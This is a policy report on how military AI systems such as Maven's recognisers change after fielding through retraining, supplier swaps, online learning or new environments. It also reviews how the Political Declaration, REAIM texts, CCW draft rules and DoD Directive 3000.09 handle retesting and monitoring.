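# Testing and Oversight Requirements for Military AI Systems That Change After Fielding

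## How fielded military AI systems change, and why test results go out of date

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in drone video, sort intelligence reports, propose targets and, in some weapons, home in on a target without a human at the controls. They usually approve such a system based on tests they run before fielding it, or putting it into service. A year later, the system or the conditions it operates in may be rather different. Developers may have retrained its model, a supplier may have replaced a component, staff may have connected new data sources, or the fighting may have moved to terrain that nobody tested. The states that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI undertook to act at the relevant stages of a system's life cycle, which leaves them to work out how long a test result remains valid.

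The best-known system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage by computer vision. The platform puts sensor data and AI detections on one map and helps staff pass a target from analyst to commander to firing unit. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

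### What a test before fielding can show

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs match the answers people have attached to a collection of examples. To make a tank recogniser, people mark the tanks in a great many images; *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, says a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. A programmer can work out what ordinary software will do by reading its rules, but nobody writes a definition of a tank into the model or can read one off its numbers. Testers therefore learn what the model does mostly by trying it. As a result, black-box components have unknown performance in untested scenarios, which the US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among its main challenges.

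In test and evaluation (T&E), testers gather evidence of how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge that evidence against stated criteria. Some of the evidence should come from operational tests, in which real users operate the system in conditions close to those of actual use. An official then weighs the evidence along with cost and military need and decides whether to field the system. The approved version and its measured performance are the baseline for assessing later changes.

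Test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the system tested, the conditions, the samples and the measures match operational reality (Richard, Frase and colleagues, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026). Standard machine learning methods make a related statistical assumption, that training and test examples come from the same underlying distribution, or roughly the same mix of scenes. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) calls the problem that arises when they don't "data shift", and cites an experiment in which a standard object detector's accuracy varied dramatically with simple changes of viewpoint.

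Covariate shift is a common form of distribution shift. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Here X is the image and Y is the correct label. For example, a tank covered in snow is still a tank, but a model trained on few such images may mislabel it. An enemy can also change which label is correct. If it starts moving rockets in civilian trucks, "harmless" is no longer a reliable label for images of those trucks.

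Engineers call a change in performance over time drift, whether the cause is the system or its operating conditions. Use alone does not make a model with fixed parameters less accurate, although Manson, in a podcast with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*), described drift as a tendency of algorithms to lose accuracy with use. If a fixed model's results get worse, something else has changed, and testers need to find out what.

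### Six ways to change, and what the version number records

Software teams track changes by numbering versions, but attaching an approval to a version number works for only some changes.

Retraining is the easiest kind of change to follow. Developers take the model away from operations, train it further on new data and release the result. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American staff collected new satellite images and had Microsoft and Amazon retrain Maven's algorithms overnight, according to Bateman and Manson. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much to develop the Maven Smart System, settled into a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers who saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. A retrained model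 normally gets a new version number, from which a unit can tell that the model has changed but not how. Because training adjusts many of the model's parameters together, a version that performs better in snow may perform worse on sand.

A supplier can also substitute a different model. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019 after employee protests, and another company maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work, as Kraus recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). According to Probasco, it became routine for Maven to add and drop algorithm companies, under a contractor that managed them all. Language models bring the same problem. The Pentagon's partnership with Anthropic, which makes Claude, collapsed in early 2026 in a dispute over how the military could use the model, and Fortune (2026) reported deals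 for OpenAI's and xAI's models. After such a switch, users may see the same screen but are working with a different model. The new model will have its own name and version number, but when a supplier updates a model that it runs itself, the customer may learn the new version number only if the supplier passes it on.

In online learning, a fielded system changes its own model during use. Public accounts of military AI offer no clear case of this. In a hypothetical example, a receiver on an aircraft could adjust its classifier of radar signals during a flight as it detects radars missing from its training data. Two aircraft could then take off with identical software and land with different models. Both would still have the old version number unless the designers had made the receiver save and number a copy of its model after every change.

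Memory has a similar effect without any training. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often keeping notes of what it has done. Suppose a planning agent stores the courses of action it drafted on Monday and draws on them on Friday. The model file and its version number have not changed, but the agent's advice on Friday depends on what it was asked on Monday. Richard and colleagues observe that the agent is then no longer the system the testers examined, even though nobody has declared a change.

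A fielded system can also change through the settings, data and tools around its model. A recogniser scores each detection, and the display shows only those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off shows operators more of the real vehicles, but also more rocks and sheds. The way the display marks a detection matters too. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's staff had to choose between marking a person with an outline box and with a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. More than 179 data feeds now enter the Maven Smart System, and GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that adding language models raised its capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. None of this requires a change to the vision model, but it affects how long a person can spend checking each detection. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024),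 in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, insist that testers should also measure the people using a system. A careful organisation gives the whole configuration a version number, because the model's own version number will not show these changes.

Finally, the environment or the enemy may change while the system stays the same. Sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make Maven's algorithms lose track of a ship, Manson told Hendrix. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", which suggests that an enemy could make it less effective by using camouflage. Neither change would show up in the system's version number. In a session that Helmer and colleagues wrote up, Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, concluded that testing has to happen again when the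 context of use or the operational environment changes, if need be quickly and in the theatre of war. Pentagon advisers Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, recommend that the department stop treating T&E as a single event and make it a process that begins at the start of the life cycle.

### Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Reporting on Maven is the fullest public account of how a military recogniser performs outside the conditions it was trained for. Early results varied. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the team sent its first algorithm, for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, to the Middle East in December 2017, and that a week into combat trials it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus writes that in Somalia, where Maven arrived the same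 month, more than half of its detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find it useful.

Later figures come from Manson's book and interviews, mainly one with The Wire China, and from Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024).

| Conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
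| Philippines, green background | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | close to 60% | York |
| Tanks in snow, reported in 2024 | 30% | York |
| Soldiers identifying tanks, reported in 2024 | 84% | York |

In Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise tanks and could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff could not use them to assess the damage from a strike. The Americans then gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms on them. Detection scores began to recover. Manson told The Wire China that this took time, but she did not say how much the scores improved.

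These figures come from journalists, who did not define accuracy. It could mean the share of real tanks that the algorithm found, or the share of its detections that were really tanks. The two can differ widely, so subtracting one row of the table from another is not reliable. The 84% for soldiers also has no separate value for snow, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 30% came from harder pictures and how much from unfamiliar ones. Still, the results fell each time the scenery moved away from the training data, and they rose when developers added images of the new scenery. The rise is better evidence than the fall that the training data was at fault.

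Accuracy problems have continued beyond Ukraine. From 2023 the Pentagon collected a huge stock of images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still not where anyone would want it. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

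An Air Force test that Defense One reported in December 2021 suggests that operators cannot count on a recogniser's confidence scores to fall when its accuracy does. Testers trained an experimental program to find one surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. They then gave it data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above.

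In one test, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An operator who saw only the confidence score would not have noticed the problem. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change reduced the program's accuracy.

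### A recogniser on reconnaissance drones

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which an army fields a vehicle recogniser on its reconnaissance drones. The model marks vehicles in the video and labels them by type, and an analyst checks each mark before anyone acts on it. In the approval test, the model found and correctly labelled 1,900 of 2,000 vehicles, or 95%, with a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point either way. The 95% doesn't account for false alarms, such as a hut marked as a truck, which testers have to count separately.

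Of the 2,000 vehicles, 1,600 stood on open ground, where the model got 1,552 right (97%). The other 400 stood among trees, and there it got 348 right (87%). The overall figure is an average, weighted by how often each setting occurs:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 87% = 95%

Now the unit moves to wooded country, where three vehicles in five stand among trees. The model is the same, and in each setting it does exactly as well as it did in the test:

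0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 87% = 91%

The error rate has risen from 5 in 100 vehicles to 9 in 100, although the version number has not changed. The approval test included no snow, so there is no measured error rate from that test for snowy conditions.

Meanwhile, the developer retrains the model every two weeks on the latest footage. This is a reasonable response to the move into the woods and may well raise the 87%, but it may also lower the 97%. By the end of the first year the drones are running version 27, while the approval test covered only version 1. The 18th Airborne Corps timed its 90-day cycle to match exercises where soldiers could try the developers' latest work. A two-week schedule produces six new versions in 90 days, so the army must either find much quicker tests or field most versions without a full test.

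## What states have agreed internationally

No treaty sets how often a state must retest a military AI system, or how far the system's performance may fall before the state must withdraw it. States have endorsed several voluntary texts on military AI in general, and have spent years drafting rules for weapons that attack without a human operator's intervention. The most detailed voluntary text commits states to testing throughout a system's life, but each state decides what that means. An army could test every release of the drone recogniser, or test one release a year and still claim to meet the commitment.

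### The Political Declaration

The United States announced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The final version has ten measures that endorsing states undertake to carry out in their armed forces. Two Pentagon advisers, one of whom helped to develop the text, explain in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) that "military AI capabilities" include not only weapons but also systems for intelligence, decision support and even payroll. The Declaration therefore covers the drone recogniser, even though it does not fire weapons.

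Under the Declaration, states should give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" and test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses across its entire life cycle. The army's definition of a use determines whether a change in conditions counts as a new use. If it defines the recogniser's use as marking vehicles on snow-free ground, open or wooded, the approval test covered that use, and a move to a snowy front is a new use that needs new tests. If it defines the use as marking vehicles in drone video, that use already included snow, and the approval test was incomplete because it left snow out. Steene and Jenks point out that a well-defined use makes rigorous testing easier. It also makes it easier to notice when a unit is using the system in conditions the testers did not examine.

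The Declaration also says developers should use methods, data sources and documentation that the state's "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. The Declaration does not call for repeating that training after an update, so an analyst who learned that version 1 of the recogniser performed poorly among trees may be watching for the wrong mistakes by version 27.

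States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the recogniser, that could mean turning off the marks and going back to plain video, provided the unit still has enough analysts to watch it.

Several of these measures were different nine months earlier, in February. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the earlier measures.

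| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that learn or update continuously | Subject them to a monitoring process, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded | Ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring" |
| Deactivation | Design systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them | Put appropriate safeguards in place, with deactivation as an example |
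| Audit | Use auditable methods, data and documentation | Make these auditable by the state's own relevant defence personnel |
| Care by personnel | Exercise appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Exercise appropriate care |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exported systems | No provision |

A state could satisfy the February clause on learning systems by setting up a monitoring process, even one that was bad at catching faults. The November wording is stricter in that it makes the state responsible for the result, but looser in that it lets the state choose the means. The state could, for instance, repeat earlier tests on every new version or rely on a runtime limit, a simpler mechanism that overrides the model when it leaves set bounds.

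But outsiders can check a process more easily than a result. An ally or a parliament can ask whether a monitoring process exists. To find out whether a safety feature has degraded, they would need test data, and Steene and Jenks write that the audit measure is not meant to give anyone outside a state's defence establishment access to information about how its systems were developed.

### What the clause on learning systems leaves open

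The clause's scope is unclear. Steene and Jenks discuss it in terms of "in-situ" learning, which would include the hypothetical aircraft receiver that adjusts its own classifier in flight. The recogniser doesn't learn in use but is retrained every fortnight. An army could call that retraining "continuously updating" or a series of ordinary releases, in which case only the general measure on life-cycle testing would apply.

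The Declaration does not list critical safety features. A stop command clearly qualifies, but accuracy is harder to classify. If a new version of a system mistakes huts for trucks twice as often as the old one, an army could class this as a loss of effectiveness rather than safety, even though a tired analyst might pass one of those huts on as a target.

Then there is the baseline. Suppose the recogniser also flags ambulances, so that analysts can rule them out as targets, and that version 1 flagged 98% of the ambulances in its approval test. The army compares each new version with the one before and tolerates a loss of up to half a percentage point. Twenty-six updates could then take the rate down to 85% without a single failed comparison:

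98% − (26 × 0.5 points) = 85%

A comparison with version 1 would have exposed the decline within a few releases. Both methods fit the Declaration's wording.

The Declaration also doesn't specify who should do the measuring or how often. The developer, the unit or a separate test office could do it. The Declaration calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for the measurements themselves. The closest thing to guidance on frequency is Steene and Jenks's comment that safeguards for learning systems should be proportional to the potential consequences of failure. By that standard, a self-guiding missile clearly needs closer checking than a payroll program, but the standard gives little help in deciding how closely to check a recogniser that only advises an analyst.

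Thirty-two states had endorsed the voluntary Declaration by 1 November 2023, and the State Department's list reached 58 about a year later, without China or Russia. At a UN conference in November 2026, the United States still favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Favouring voluntary norms is weaker than actively supporting the Declaration, and earlier that year the United States had declined to sign a newer voluntary document on the same subject.

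### The REAIM summits and the General Assembly

That document came from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023 and ended with a Call to Action, which the United States and China endorsed. Its signatories warned that adopting AI without enough research, testing and assurance could cause inadvertent harm, and that adopting it too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

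In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, committing themselves to further discussion of measures such as testing and evaluation protocols and continuous monitoring. China took part but did not endorse it. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, signed a text that covers risk assessment, robust testing and operator training. The United States and China did not sign it.

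Over three years, testing became more prominent in the REAIM texts, while support for them among the largest military powers declined. None of the texts sets a threshold or schedule for retesting a system that has changed.

In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at all stages of its life cycle. The law therefore applies to later versions of a system as fully as to the first. Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution. It contains no testing standard, and the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons mainly called for a report and consultations.

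### Draft rules for autonomous weapons

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, have produced more detailed wording. The treaty's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair then produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments.

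In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to move ahead, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, support had grown to more than 70 states.

Two provisions in the 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) apply directly to change after fielding. The first is that states should ensure that a weapon cannot make significant changes to its own mission parameters, by real-time machine learning or otherwise, unless a human intervenes. The second is that if any further development or modification has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects, states should review it for compliance with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs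 conduct in war.

The clause on mission parameters is narrower than it looks. The draft does not define the term, but a neighbouring clause lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Suppose a drone may strike only tanks, within a set area, for one hour. If it learns in flight and changes how it identifies tanks, all of those limits stay the same, but it may now hit things that it would have ignored at take-off.

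The clause on modifications could catch this, if states count learning in flight as a modification. It also covers ordinary retraining, but there the difficulty is the word "significant". Suppose the army builds the recogniser into a weapon that attacks by itself, and a new version scores 95% on open ground (down from 97%) and 92% among trees (up from 87%). With the mix of scenes in the approval test, the overall score falls slightly, from 95% to 94.4%. In the wooded country where the unit now operates it rises from 91% to 93.2%:

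0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 92% = 93.2%

Whether that impact is significant depends on the mix of scenes and on how much weight the army gives to the worse result in the open. The army can't know the size of the impact until it has tested the new version, so in practice a rule that applies only to significant modifications requires some testing of every modification.

The December text says briefly that states should conduct testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand what the weapons can do in different circumstances. The July 2026 draft went further, with provisions on testing in realistic and variable environments and on making target identification, selection and engagement adequately predictable and reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflict, urged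 states to keep these provisions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats them as essential to meaningful human control. Testing in variable environments would matter for the recogniser, whose approval test included trees but no snow.

The group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, produced compromises. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, which Austria and Brazil regretted, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also softened a passage about understanding the weapons, reasoning that nobody can guarantee that people understand something, only that it is possible for them to. He chose the term "material" throughout because he found words like "substantially" too ambiguous, but "material" seems no clearer for an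 engineer comparing two sets of test scores.

The clause on mission parameters seems to have survived in some form. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that it understood paragraph 36D to allow a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. The group adopted its report by consensus that day. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

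An update could bring a system under the adopted definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained that the definition depends on capability, whatever the designers' purpose. The drone recogniser as fielded falls outside it because its marks go to an analyst before any attack. But if a supplier's update let the recogniser send its marks straight to an armed drone, the two together would have the capability, even if the army never used it.

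Aurel Sari makes a related point in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that identify and strike a target may differ from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say beforehand which combination is the weapon system. This complicates testing, because testers need to know what they are testing.

### The review conference of November 2026

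States took the report to the CCW's review conference in Geneva. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account openly critical of the outcome, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the proposal had been weakened to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

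The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide on its legal form only after that. A system updated every two weeks would go through 52 versions during the two-year mandate. Switzerland, which presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but decisions require consensus, so the number of supporters did not affect the outcome.

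### Whether to ban weapons that learn

China has objected to learning weapons more explicitly than most states, though within a narrow definition. In a 2018 working paper for the same expert group, it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, indiscriminate effects, the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started, and "evolution". It defined evolution as a device learning on its own through contact with its environment and expanding its functions in a way "exceeding human expectations". In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe the weapons it considered unacceptable.

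China's position is usually read as treating a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A missile that rewrites its own target model in flight would fall outside the ban if it had a working stop command. A weapon retrained by its developer would also fall outside it, because the device isn't learning on its own. China is right to worry about weapons that learn on their own, but its position would exclude few weapons that an army is likely to want.

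The ICRC supports the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and it links this prohibition to the draft's requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. This test applies regardless of how the weapon became unpredictable. A weapon with a fixed model could fail it if a unit used the weapon somewhere nobody had tried it. A weapon that learns could pass if its designers had limited the learning tightly enough for commanders to foresee the results.

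This approach fits the problem of change after fielding better than China's does, since performance can shift without any learning. It is also harder to apply, because it means judging how much unpredictability is too much, which requires test results from the conditions of use.

In addition to predictability, the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. Retesting the model would not prevent this mistake, because it can happen even if the model recognises the bus perfectly.

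Russia opposes binding rules, contending that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Türkiye insisted in September that the report should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nobody should read it as requiring states to share source code or training data.

Voluntary texts have practical advantages too. The Declaration had 32 endorsements less than nine months after its first version, while states have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. The Declaration also covers systems such as the recogniser, which the CCW talks largely leave out.

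Most governments at the conference answered that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. That seems right about testing, because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks but contains no method for finding out whether a system update has made one more likely. Gaining those endorsements quickly also meant dropping the Declaration's passage on exports and its requirement that systems be designed so that they can be deactivated.

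Even if states had made the December 2025 draft binding word for word, it would have legally required them to review significant modifications but still left each state to decide which modifications were significant.

### What binds a state today

The existing law of armed conflict binds states regardless of what they have signed on AI. Steene and Jenks note that its fundamental principles are customary law, which applies to every state, and that the Declaration does not add to or change those obligations. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons for legality. Sari warns that the broad definition in the September report could extend this duty to sensors and software that might feed into an autonomous weapon.

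The September report uses "must" in several places, but Türkiye, which is not a party to that protocol, said it reads the word as referring to obligations a state already has. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty. The REAIM documents are political commitments, and the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject are recommendations.

If its government had endorsed the Declaration, the army with the drones would break a political promise by fielding version 27 without a test. That alone would not break any international rule on AI. The legal risk comes later, when a commander relies on the recogniser in an attack. Humanitarian law requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions. A commander who relied on the system in snow, knowing that nobody had tried it in those conditions, would find it harder to show that they had taken reasonable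 precautions.

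## What United States rules require

The Pentagon has had written rules on retesting autonomous weapons since 2012, about ten years before the United States announced the Political Declaration. The rules appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, which governs weapons that select targets or help an operator do so. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023. The directive is department policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the president ordered a rewrite, and the armed services committees of both chambers approved their own provisions that month.

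### Which systems Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank potential targets. The testing rules apply to both. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials, a step called senior review. Even if this review is waived in an urgent case, the testing rules still apply.

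The directive's 2023 text excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. If the army in the running example were American, the directive would not apply to its vehicle recogniser as long as the model stayed on unarmed reconnaissance drones. If the army put the same model on an armed drone and let an operator choose targets from its marks, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon and the testing rules would apply. This distinction is odd because a hut marked as a truck can lead to a wrongful strike in both cases, since an analyst can pass the reconnaissance drone's mark to another aircraft.

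The AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 still apply to systems outside the directive. These principles cover well-defined uses, life-cycle testing and deactivation, as does the Declaration that 58 states endorsed, so much of the Declaration was already American policy.

### Testing after a change

Both versions of the directive require developmental tests and realistic operational tests before fielding. Engineers use developmental tests to find faults while they are building a system. Both versions also require verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need.

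The rule on later changes takes effect after initial operational test and evaluation, the main operational test of a new system. The 2012 version required any further changes to go through verification, validation and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Department of Defense kept that phrase in January 2023, a month before the United States announced the Declaration. The Declaration's clause on learning systems uses nearly the same words, almost certainly taken from the rule.

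The directive is stricter than the clause based on it. It covers any change to the system, so an American weapon with a model retrained every two weeks needs testing, not just monitoring, whether or not anyone calls it "continuously updating".

The 2023 revision changed several of the details:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the measures should achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
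| Changes after the main operational test | Verification, validation and testing | "Appropriate" verification, validation and testing, plus collection of system data, as the operational test director directs |
| Method of checking safety features | A regression test of the software | "Best-available DoD means and methods" |
| New or revised operating states | Integrated testing of each | "Appropriate and tailored additional T&E", as the operational test director directs |
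| Reprogramming | No provision | Tests to confirm that autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" |
| Changes in the operating environment | No provision for retesting | Monitoring to identify when they require more testing |

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to find what has become worse. For the recogniser on an armed drone, the 2012 rule would have required 26 regression tests in the first year, one for each update. If an update lowered the recogniser's score on open ground from 97% to 95%, a large enough repeat of the approval test would detect the drop. Repeating that test could not show how the recogniser performs in snow, because the original test didn't include snow.

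The newer wording lets testers choose a method that suits the change, such as a simulation of snowy terrain. It also replaces a minimum that an outsider could check, running a regression test, with a requirement to use the best available methods, and whether a programme has done that is a matter of opinion. The terms "appropriate" and "as directed" similarly leave more to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the department, so how well the 2023 rule works depends heavily on that office.

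Neither version specifies whether testers should compare a new model with the previous release or with the approved baseline to see whether safety features "degrade". The ambulance example showed that testers can miss 26 small losses if they compare each release only with the one before it. The 2023 glossary doesn't define critical safety features. The rule on changes also doesn't require testers to finish before units receive the new version, although testing afterwards would largely defeat the rule's purpose.

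The 2023 version does close one loophole, which concerns prototypes. It defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and both this definition and the testing rules apply regardless of how the weapon was acquired, so a service cannot avoid the rules by calling a weapon used in combat an experiment.

### Operating states and machine learning

The directive has a separate rule for changes in a system's operating states, and the rule fits ordinary software better than trained models. The 2023 glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a state transition matrix as one that describes the system's ability to move between states.

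An armed drone might have four states: flying to its area, searching, waiting for an operator's confirmation, and attacking. A matrix with four rows and four columns records which state can follow which. In the approved version, the drone can attack only after waiting for confirmation. An update that let it go straight from searching to attacking would change only one of the 16 entries, but the drone could then attack without the operator's confirmation. Under both versions of the directive, a change to the matrix may require new operational testing of the whole system.

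Retraining the recogniser would not change any of the grid's 16 entries, because the grid records which moves between states are possible, not how often the drone makes them or what it has seen when it does. If the new model mistakes 2 huts in 100 for trucks, where the old one mistook 1, the drone will ask its operator to confirm twice as many huts, but its states and the possible moves between them will stay the same.

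One could read the directive more broadly and argue that each retraining produces a new operating state, because a model's parameters are also a set of variables that reflect the status of the system. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, seems to take this view. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) summarizes the directive as requiring new testing after a change in operating state, "for example, due to machine learning". Neither version of the directive's testing rules mentions machine learning, so the example is the service's own.

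Retraining requires some testing under both readings, because the general rule covers any change, but the amount differs. Testers must confirm that an ordinary change has not degraded critical safety features. For a new operating state, they must characterise how the system behaves in it, which for a recogniser would mean measuring its errors across different kinds of terrain and target. The broader reading is safer, but it would require that larger effort every two weeks.

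Taken literally, the general rule covers a weapon that adjusts its own model between take-off and attack, but nobody can test the adjusted model in those few minutes. A programme would have to either test the range of possible adjustments in advance or switch off in-flight learning, and the directive doesn't specify which.

### Monitoring and rapid reprogramming

The most useful 2023 addition for systems that change after fielding requires the service that owns a weapon to provide for monitoring to identify when "changes to the system design or operational environment require additional T&E". The stated purpose is to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised parties.

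The 2012 rule required new tests only when the system changed. When the unit with the recogniser moved into the woods, the recogniser's error rate rose from 5 to 9 vehicles in 100, but its version stayed the same, so the 2012 rule would not have applied. The 2023 rule would cover the move if the recogniser were part of a weapon. For weapons that go through senior review, the officials must also verify before fielding that a system is in place to monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way units use the weapon.

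Before approving an autonomous weapon for fielding, the reviewing officials must verify that tests have shown the developers can reprogramme it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Under this requirement, the ability to change is a safety feature. If the weapon's recogniser starts marking ambulances as trucks, it is better to wait two weeks for a corrected model than a year. But each correction also needs testing, so a programme that can retrain a model in two weeks but needs three months to test it only partly serves the requirement's purpose.

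The directive sets no numerical standards for testing or reliability, such as an interval between tests or a maximum error rate. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing priorities on several matters, including "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable for weapons, but it leaves whoever approves the system to decide what level is acceptable.

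### Where the detailed testing rules belong

The directive leaves the details to several offices. The operational test director sets standards for testing changes and for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons.

The Department of Defense's instruction *Test and Evaluation* (2020) covers equipment of all kinds, and the directive relies on it for repeated tests of a weapon's resistance to cyberattack. Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for the department to follow in operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebook offers advice on developmental testing of these systems, which a programme may adapt. The guidebook's warning about untested scenarios supports the 2023 rule on changed environments.

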